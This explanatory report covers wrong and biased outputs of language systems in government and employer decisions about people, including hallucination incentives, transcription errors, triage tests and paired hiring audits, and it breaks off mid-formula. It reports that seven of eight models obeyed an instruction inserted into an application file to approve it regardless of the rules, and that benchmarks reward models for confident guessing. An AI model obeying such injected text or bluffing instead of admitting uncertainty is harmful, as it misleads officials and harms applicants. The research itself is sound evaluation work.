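# Wrong and Biased Outputs of Language Systems in Decisions About People, and How to Judge When a System Is Ready

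## How language systems enter decisions about people

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. An NLP system is any software that processes human language, from a spam filter to a chatbot. Most new ones run on a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text to predict and generate text and can be used for many tasks. Over the past few years, governments, employers, hospitals and insurers have begun using these systems in high-stakes decisions, meaning those that seriously affect a person's liberty, health, income, work, education or legal status. For example, caseworkers at the UK Home Office have tried out tools that summarise asylum interviews. In most of these settings, the software does a smaller language task that feeds into the decision and does not make the decision itself, but errors in that task can still affect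 the person concerned.

### The jobs they do

Ranking puts people or files in order. Tools that rate, rank or score candidates are among the common uses of AI in US federal hiring, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) by Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency. Classifying sorts text into categories. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that two tools at the US Administration for Children and Families pick out grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes.

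Some language systems summarise files. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, has a tool for the "Summarization of Clinical Data", listed in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Others transcribe speech into text, which any telephone system must do to respond to what callers say; the VA runs a "VoiceBot" in its call centres. Other systems answer questions, ideally from a fixed set of documents. According to the UK government, its Foreign Office uses AI to get information faster to Britons who need help abroad, and other departments use AI for a modest form of drafting, improving their job adverts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) describes GCTranslate, a translation tool that Canada's federal departments have had since September 2025 and that shortens the wait for official documents in English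 and French.

One product often does several of these tasks in sequence. A hiring tool may transcribe an interview, summarise the transcript and score the summary, so a wrongly transcribed word can affect the score.

### From text to decision

The steps are the same whatever the job. The model takes in text and produces an output, a person or a rule acts on that output, and the result affects someone who may or may not be able to appeal.

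An invented benefits claim shows how an error can enter at each link. The example is realistic enough, because *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the UK government's Data in government blog, mentions tools that help officials assess who is eligible for benefits. Suppose Rosa Lima, a cleaner with a back injury, applies for a disability payment. Her doctor writes in a letter that she can walk 50 metres.

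An official interviews Lima by telephone, in Portuguese, through translation software. She explains that she walks to the shop on good days. The English transcript omits "on good days", so her file contains an error before any model summarises it.

*Output.* An LLM condenses Lima's forty-page file into one page and gives her walking distance as 500 metres. This is a hallucination, output that states something false, or something its source does not support, as if it were fact. A summary with no false statements could do the same damage by leaving out the doctor's letter. If the system made such mistakes more often in files that began in Portuguese than in files that began in English, it would also show bias, a systematic difference in how a system treats people or groups that the purpose of the decision does not justify. Someone would have to compare many files to detect this bias.

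*Action.* The caseworker has twenty-five claims to clear that day and refuses this one after looking only at the summary. The doctor's letter, two clicks away, contradicts the summary. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. In another office, a rule might refuse every claim with a walking distance above 200 metres without a caseworker looking at it.

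*Effect.* Lima loses the income. The error can also spread, for instance if the housing office takes the refusal as proof that she is fit for work. If the system's task is to flag ineligible claims, hers is a false positive, an eligible claim that the system flagged. A false negative is an ineligible claim that the system fails to flag. Claimants bear the cost of false positives, while taxpayers bear most of the cost of false negatives. Adjusting a system to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

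The refusal letter cites "insufficient limitation of mobility" but leaves out the 500-metre figure, so Lima cannot contest it. If she appeals anyway, the reviewing officer may open the same summary.

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines a hazard as a potential source of an adverse outcome, a harm as the outcome once it has happened, and a risk as the probability that the hazard turns into harm combined with the size of its impact. The false 500 metres is a hazard, but it does not harm Lima if the caseworker opens the doctor's letter. The same error from the same model can therefore carry a small risk in one office and a large one in the next, and testing the model alone cannot reveal that difference.

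Caseworkers also misread doctors' letters without software. The fair standard for the whole chain is therefore its comparator, meaning how the office would decide without the system, and that may well be an overworked official with a forty-page file. Software mainly changes how often the same error is repeated. One tired official's mistake usually spoils one claim, while a flaw in a tool that every office uses recurs in every file that triggers it. A badly written manual has the same effect.

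### Deciding and informing

The 200-metre rule in the example decides, because its output leads to a refusal without anyone intervening, while the summary only informs. An output that only informs can still settle the matter, although agencies tend to present this arrangement as the safe one because a person signs the decision, and sometimes it is. An official who sees only the summary cannot consider a fact it omits. If a recruiter has time to open only the top 50 files in a ranking of 400 applicants, the ranking rules out the other 350, although nobody decides to reject them. Even a draft can have this effect, since interview questions written by software determine what every later candidate has to answer.

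US federal policy tries to capture this with the phrase "principal basis". Under a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's civil rights, employment or access to public services. High-impact uses need extra safeguards. Kupor explains that when OPM applies the test to hiring, the inquiry is "functional, not formal". If an official examines the application and would reach the same result from the source documents, the official's own judgement justifies the decision and the AI output is not its principal basis. If the official approves the output without looking at the record, or gives a reason that merely restates the machine's, the output is the principal basis, even if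 the official signs the decision. Whether a résumé-screening tool's use is high-impact can therefore depend on how officials use its output.

This seems to describe correctly how informing a decision becomes making it, but it is hard to apply as a rule, because it depends on what an official was thinking and the agency that wants to use the tool makes the assessment. FedScoop found 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the outlet that many agencies gave "principal basis" as the reason, and called the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to answer. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal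 government* (2026), which draws on Wirtschafter's analysis, identified 32 uses that agencies had listed in 2024 as affecting rights or safety and downgraded in 2025, nine of them in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. Agencies cited "principal basis" for more than half of the downgrades. Brookings attributes the phrase to the Trump administration, though the Federation of American Scientists points out that the Biden administration's 2024 guidance already contained it.

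The UK uses a broader criterion. In a parliamentary answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray described a public register of algorithmic tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public". The tool that produced Lima's summary would belong on that register even if the caseworker had opened every page of her file.

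### How common this is in 2026

The fullest official count comes from the United States, where federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Brookings calculates a rise of 69% in a year, while Government Executive reports 105%, using a lower 2024 total of 1,757. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting, not its strategy. About half of the entries, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

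The 445 uses that agencies classed as high-impact, about 12% of the total, are more relevant to decisions about people. The VA accounts for 215 of them. Brookings also sorted the inventory by purpose and found 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support services and benefits processing, 166 at the VA for health and medical services, and 170 at the Department of Justice for law enforcement. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of the safeguard information that OMB requires, so outsiders can more easily learn that a system exists than whether anyone has tested it.

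These numbers include many systems that have nothing to do with language, such as image analysis and satellites, and one entry may affect a dozen people or a million. They also leave out some uses of language systems. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each one, unless the use is high-impact. That gap matters more now that many government employees have chatbots. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. If a caseworker pastes a claimant's file into a general-purpose chatbot, the inventory may not record it.

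Other governments publish less. Canada's first register covers over 400 systems at 42 institutions, from early research to full operation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat mentions AI that helps recalculate Employment Insurance claims and speed up routine, low-risk applications for work permits. Data in government counted 59 records in the UK register in May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 by spring 2026. Central government was still phasing in mandatory reporting over that period, so the increase probably reflects greater disclosure more than greater use.

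Estimates of the share of employers using AI range from a tenth to nine tenths, depending on the survey question. SHRM, the US-based professional body for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026). It found that 39% had AI in their HR function and 27% used it in recruiting, where common tasks include extracting data from résumés and matching candidates to jobs. Among the largest organisations, 60% had AI in HR. Over half of respondents said they did not formally measure whether their AI investments worked.

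The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, and found it at 90% of firms in the United States, an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. This definition includes ordinary scheduling software, and many of the tools contain no AI. Software that evaluates workers, which comes closest to a high-stakes decision, was much rarer outside the United States, at 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan. According to a study for the European Commission, which Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews, a quarter of European workplaces automate managers' decisions.

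Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that in 2025, 11.8% of EU businesses used AI to analyse written text, 8.8% to generate written or spoken language and 7.2% to turn speech into text, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share using it to analyse text had risen by 4.9 percentage points in a year. These figures cover all uses, so the share of businesses using language tools in decisions about people must be smaller. Together, the surveys suggest that using language systems in such decisions is common among large employers and agencies, still a minority practice elsewhere, and growing quickly.

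### How researchers' warnings developed

Researchers had already argued over single applications, such as a system to predict prison terms, but the first widely used list of the risks came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like chatbots, and wider harms to jobs and the environment. It marks each risk as already observed or only anticipated. Several would fit Rosa Lima's claim, but they fall in different areas. The false walking distance belongs under misinformation, which includes material harm from poor information in medicine or law. Weaker performance for Portuguese speakers belongs under discrimination. The closest entry to the caseworker's misplaced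 trust is over-reliance on human-like systems. The paper does not connect these risks within a single decision because Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that depend on specific applications. They also did not weigh benefits.

Two years later Derczynski and colleagues started from that omission. They argued that general taxonomies are too broad for assessing any one deployment, while the documentation developers publish with a model is too narrow, since many risks recur across models. They proposed "risk cards", which each name a risk, who may suffer which kind of harm, what has to happen before the harm occurs, and sample outputs. They also set Weidinger's categories beside a scheme by Shelby and colleagues that includes "allocative harms", the loss of an opportunity or of money, which a refused claim can cause.

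*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 200 studies selected from 1,986 records and groups the harms by stage in a system's life, from the collection of training data to its use in the world. The last stage includes the heading "High-Stakes Decision Making", with cases from medicine, finance, criminal justice and emergency triage. This grouping is more useful than the error rates reported within it, which are taken from other papers and mostly concern older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

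Over four years, attention moved from what a model might produce to what happens when a particular office uses it for a particular purpose. In this report, "readiness" follows the later view and means that the evidence and safeguards are sufficient for one system in one use. An LLM that is ready to polish a job advert may be far from ready to summarise Lima's medical file.

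## How wrong outputs arise

Rosa Lima's file contains two errors with different causes. The transcript omits the words "on good days", and the summary gives 50 metres as 500. Comparing the summary with the doctor's letter would catch the second error but not the first, because the letter never mentioned good days. Language systems make at least six kinds of error: they invent facts, leave facts out, transcribe speech incorrectly, mistranslate it, give different answers to the same case at different times, and give a correct answer to the wrong question.

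### Invented facts

Developers train an LLM in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining produces hallucinations and that the way the field tests models keeps post-training from removing them. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI.

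Their argument about pretraining starts from an easier task, which is to look at a statement and sort it as valid or false. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can count everything above a certain probability as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

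The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and real frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and most facts have far more wrong answers than right ones, so the first term dominates. Statements that are hard to sort into right and wrong are therefore also hard to generate correctly. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so if the training text never gives someone's birthday, nothing in it distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

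This implies, roughly, that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times. Cleaning the data would not solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the training text has no errors.

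The private details of a benefits claimant usually appear nowhere in the training text, which is a good reason never to rely on a model's memory for facts about a person. The estimate applies much less to Lima's 500 metres, because the correct figure was in the file. Kalai and colleagues give a small example of an error that contradicts the model's own input. In 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard for them to count single letters, and more training facts would not have helped DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got the count right by spelling the word out.

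### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks (standard tests) developers use to compare models discourage it. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. If a correct answer earns one point and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn none, a model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Developers select models partly on these scores and so end up favouring the ones that guess.

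The remedy is negative marking that the question itself announces. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right. At a threshold of 0.75 it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 0.9 it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain. The right threshold for an actual office depends on what each kind of mistake costs there.

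*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, adds an experiment with 4,326 factual questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, the researchers asked the model each question twice and withheld the answer if the two responses disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a ranking by accuracy would have put the safer version lower. When the questions stated how they would be marked, all four models scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty tested for wrong answers. Without it, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so a model that refused every question would have scored higher.

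The mathematics is solid for pretrained models. The claim about benchmarks is plausible but less certain, because the experiment shows which version a marking scheme would favour but doesn't test what would happen if developers trained models under that scheme. Kalai and colleagues also reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, since a database that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise returns "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it would be of limited use to a caseworker.

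### How often current models guess

*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses to measure guessing. The benchmark has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields including law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of these that the model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know.

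The firm put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in its November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Its October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These differences suggest that how often a model guesses depends heavily on how its developer trains it, which fits the argument about incentives.

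The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 6 of the other 10 has a rate of 60% and gives 6 wrong answers. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 12 of the other 60 has a rate of only 20% but gives twice as many wrong answers. The rate is therefore more useful when read alongside accuracy, on which models rank in a different order. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score.

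Other measures with the same name give very different numbers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same edit. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of performance. An office buying a summarising tool should ask what any such rate counts. Even a careful measure of how models recall facts is little evidence of how faithfully they summarise a forty-page file.

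### Omissions in summaries

A summary leaves out most of its source. An LLM selects what to keep using patterns learned in training, which tend to favour the main story. But an official applying a legal test often needs a detail, such as a date, an exception or the word "sometimes". Unless the instructions spell out the test, nothing marks a qualifier like "on good days" as more important than the name of a shop. Long files make this harder, because a sentence on page 31 may matter only in combination with one on page 4.

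Omissions are also harder to detect than invented statements. A reader can check a suspicious statement by looking for it in the source, but to notice an omission, they have to read the source and know which facts the decision depends on, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Scoring can make this worse. If an office counts only false statements, a very short summary will score well because it contains few statements that could be false. A better test is to list in advance the facts that the decision depends on, then count how many appear intact in the summary.

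### Misheard and mistranslated words

Speech recognition systems choose words based on both the sound and how likely each word is to follow the others. When the line is bad or two people talk at once, the system fills in unclear words with likely ones. It therefore tends to replace rare words, such as surnames and medicine names, with common ones, and the resulting sentence reads normally.

Some systems also produce text where nobody spoke. In the best-known study, *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) examined transcripts made in 2023 with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and found invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of them. These were more common when speakers paused for longer. Developers have since replaced the models of that period, so the 1% figure should not be used to estimate a current product's error rate, but it is still worth testing whether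 the product invents text during pauses.

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Every error counts equally, however much it changes the meaning. If "I can't walk far" becomes "I can walk far" in a 2,000-word interview, the word error rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, but the meaning of the claim is reversed. A low rate therefore indicates that the transcript is accurate overall, but any particular fact in it may still be wrong.

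Translation adds errors because languages differ in what they require a speaker to state. The Portuguese sentence *Foi à loja* can mean that he, she or you went to the shop. English needs a pronoun, so the system has to infer one from the context or guess. In an asylum interview, a wrong pronoun could change the account of who did what to whom. Legal and medical terms also often lack an exact equivalent. Systems have less text to learn from in some languages and dialects, which contributes to the differences between groups covered in the next section.

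Errors accumulate when a product transcribes, translates and then summarises. If each step preserves a given fact 98% of the time, and the steps fail independently, about 6% of facts are lost or altered by the end. Later steps rarely correct earlier errors, because the summariser receives fluent English text without the recording. Line quality, accent, language and subject all affect the error rate, so an office needs to measure it on its own interviews, with a bilingual reviewer who checks the facts that matter.

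### Different answers to the same case

An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next word, and most products then choose among the likely words partly at random. The same file can therefore produce different text each time it is processed. Often only the phrasing changes, but the substance changes too when the model lacks the relevant knowledge and several answers seem about equally likely. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes this pattern, known as confabulation. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

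Newer models still respond inconsistently to the same request on harder tasks. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) sent Claude Opus 5.5 the same request for a child-welfare prediction model 30 times. The code took the right approach in 24 responses and the wrong one in six. An analyst who asked only once would not have known which kind of response they had received.

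Two officials given the same file may also disagree, so some variation in a system's answers is not in itself a reason to reject it. Repeating a question can expose unstable answers, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the tool's advice on how urgently to seek care, known as triage. They ran the test on 9–11 January, when the tool used a version of GPT-5 mini, according to their supplement.

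The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. The prompt required one of four answers: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians decided which answers were correct. Half of the cases had one correct answer, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring answers.

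Among the clear cases, the tool did best in the middle of the scale, with 93% correct at level B and 77% at level C. It recommended too little care in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), advising patients to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. For non-urgent cases, it recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses (65%), but never the emergency department.

The 52% comes from two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. One asthma response identified an early sign of failing breathing but treated it as less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the version without test results, the tool gave answer C in 15 of 16 runs, so asking again would not have revealed a problem. The researchers tested four textbook emergencies as well, including stroke and severe allergic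 reaction, and the tool missed none in 128 responses. They suggest that it handles classic presentations well but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is likely to develop.

Irrelevant details changed some responses. When a patient mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case. The remarks that minimised symptoms changed the recommended level in 13.3% of borderline responses, compared with 3.3% without them. The published odds ratio of 11.7 makes this fourfold increase seem larger. Of the 32 changed answers, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted, so the remarks seldom turned a safe answer into an unsafe one in this test. In clear cases, they had no significant effect. The study was too small to rule out differences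 by race or sex.

OpenAI told Pulse Today, a British publication for general practitioners, that the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues did not reflect how people typically use the tool and that the company continually updates the model. The study's review file shows that the journal's reviewers had raised related doubts. One thought the prompts were unlike anything a real patient would write, and also pointed out that the study does not really contain 960 separate tests if the 16 variations barely change the answers.

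Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the format itself. They gave the original vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed how the models received and answered them. On the four emergency vignettes, the share of under-triage depended greatly on the format:

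| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt with its required answer format | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, free answer | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, one letter only | 21% |

In the patient-style free answers, the LLM judges rated every miss as level C. Typically the model told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a test came back high or breathing got worse. This advice counts as a failure when scored as a single letter, but it may be sensible as the first turn of a conversation. In a separate experiment, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter for an asthma case in 25 attempts, yet recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation fixes triage failures, but the authors have since withdrawn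 that as a general claim.

The criticism weakens the 52% figure, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Most of what remains of the original finding is a dispute over asthma, which all six models also tended to rate below the emergency level when given only symptoms. The physician who audited the answers did not share the original study's view that the asthma case was an emergency. It would be wrong to tell patients either that the tool misses half of all emergencies or that researchers have shown it to be safe.

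Later models still make such errors, at rates that differ between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares models on respiratory questions and reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Tests on written cases may also make all of these systems look more accurate than they are in use. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which an LLM gave accurate advice on its own but did far worse when members of the public supplied the information. Some users left out symptoms or misread the reply.

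### Emotional stories and fixed rules

Language systems seem to resist irrelevant wording better when the task has explicit rules. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether hardship stories change decisions in healthcare, finance and education. In one scenario, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version of the file adds a vivid account of housing insecurity and danger, and another adds a neutral passage of about the same length, for instance on a botanical garden, but neither should affect the decision. A third version raises the credit score to 700, which should change the decision.

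Across eight models, the stories had almost no effect. The researchers report a Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions, of 0.003. For an approval rate near 50%, this is a change of about 0.15 percentage points. They cite earlier studies of people with values from 0.3 to 0.8, where 0.3 would mean a shift of about 15 points. The comparison is approximate because those people did different tasks, but it does favour the software. In an additional test with immigration cases, the shift was also small, at 0.8 points.

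In the same experiment, the models responded correctly to changed evidence, like the higher credit score, in only 82% of tests. Seven of the eight also followed an inserted instruction to approve the application regardless of the rules, which is a risk wherever applicants write part of the file. Chun and Elkins limit their conclusion to tasks with explicit rules, and they deliberately wrote stories that contained no relevant facts, though real hardship stories often do. The borderline triage cases in the ChatGPT Health test left more room for judgement, and in those cases a relative's reassurance did change the answer.

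### A correct answer to the wrong question

A system can read its input and calculate correctly but still be useless for a decision because it estimates something other than what the decision-maker needs to know. One widely used US health algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Zhang and Coston studied a related mistake that arises when analysts ask an LLM to write a prediction model.

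Their main example is a child-welfare hotline. Workers decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody intervenes. The researchers use a further report within six months as a stand-in for harm. Past records include cases where workers intervened, which can hide the risk. In an invented group of 100 similar families, workers investigated and helped 80, of whom 8 had a further report. Of the 20 families left alone, 8 had one. The overall rate is 16%, but the rate without intervention is 40%. A model trained on all 100 records would score such families at 16% and might recommend against investigating them, because the help that followed past investigations had lowered the overall rate.

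The model should estimate E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention for a person with characteristics *X*. A model trained on every record instead estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under past decisions. One remedy is to train only on people who received no intervention.

Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic for code in three settings: child welfare, enrolment in a healthcare programme and job training. They varied the information in the request and collected 9,240 responses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the code, and one of the researchers checked a sample of its scores. The table gives the share of responses whose code aimed at the right target. Its older group includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the newer one includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

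| Setting | Older models, no guidance | Newer models, no guidance | Older models, setting described | Newer models, setting described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

The newer models needed only a plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions. The researchers suspect that the employment results are better because the dataset is well known and the models may have been trained on discussions of it.

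The request without guidance never named the target, so a model that predicted recorded outcomes arguably did what the analyst asked. In child welfare, 57% of the newer models' responses without guidance mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes but used code that ignored this. Most of those included a warning that the code did not predict risk without intervention. Such a warning is much better than a false assurance, which was rare among the newer models, but it helps only if the analyst reads it and understands that the model is unsuitable for the decision.

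Even correct code depends on assumptions about the data. Training on families who were not investigated works only if, among families with the same recorded characteristics, workers' decisions about whom to investigate did not depend on unrecorded factors that also affect the risk. Hotline workers may well consider such factors, for instance when a caller sounds frightened. When the newer models were told to train on untreated cases but were not given the assumptions, only 21% of their responses mentioned any of them.

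## How biased outputs arise and how bias is measured

Finding bias requires comparing many people who differ only in the trait of interest. Rosa Lima's file alone therefore can't show whether the software that dropped "on good days" from her interview is biased against Portuguese speakers.

### Where bias comes from

An LLM learns to predict text that people wrote, and people write about some groups differently from others. If the training text mentions men more often than women near the word "engineer", a model that predicts well will learn that association. A first name in a job application can then slightly change the probability of every word that follows, including a final "yes" or "no", even if nobody wrote a discriminatory rule.

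Post-training can bias outputs in the opposite direction. Developers use human feedback and other corrections to make models less prejudiced, but these corrections can go too far. An and colleagues audited five models and found that all five scored women above equally qualified men, while most scored Black men below equally qualified white men. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they suggest that both causes of bias were at work. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the audit measured outputs and did not examine training.

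A model also needs some signal of who the person is, and names are a strong one. Webster (*Fairness Is Not Enough*, 2025) asked each model to guess the gender and ethnicity behind every test name before auditing its hiring advice, and all the guesses matched what was intended. Deleting the name leaves other signals in place. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) added a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

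The wording of a task can determine whether a model's preference affects its decisions. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, told five models to act as a professor whom other researchers ask for articles, data or a CV. When one person asked, the models always approved the request, whatever the person's country. When the prompt described two people and only one could receive the material, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, a group of mostly poorer countries, while two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the Global North. Testing only single requests would have missed these preferences. A hiring test should make the model choose between candidates, because jobs are limited too.

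### A paired audit, step by step

A paired audit gives a system two files that are identical except for one trait, and compares the results. Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied it to 14 LLMs.

The researchers started with about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate files for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers gave each model one file at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to call the candidate back for a phone interview. This gave 24,024 complete pairs per model.

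The basic result is the gap between the two callback rates, in percentage points:

gap = (share of white-named files with "yes" − share of Black-named files with "yes") × 100

A positive gap favours white names. Suppose a smaller audit of 1,000 pairs gives these results:

| | Black-named file: yes | Black-named file: no |
|---|---|---|
| White-named file: yes | 400 | 30 |
| White-named file: no | 15 | 555 |

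The white-named files received 430 callbacks and the Black-named files 415, so the gap is 43.0 − 41.5 = 1.5 points.

McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain such a gap. It ignores the 955 pairs in which both files received the same decision and uses only the other 45. Call the number of pairs in which only the white-named file succeeded *b*, and the number in which only the Black-named file succeeded *c*. If the name made no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal. The test statistic is

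(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

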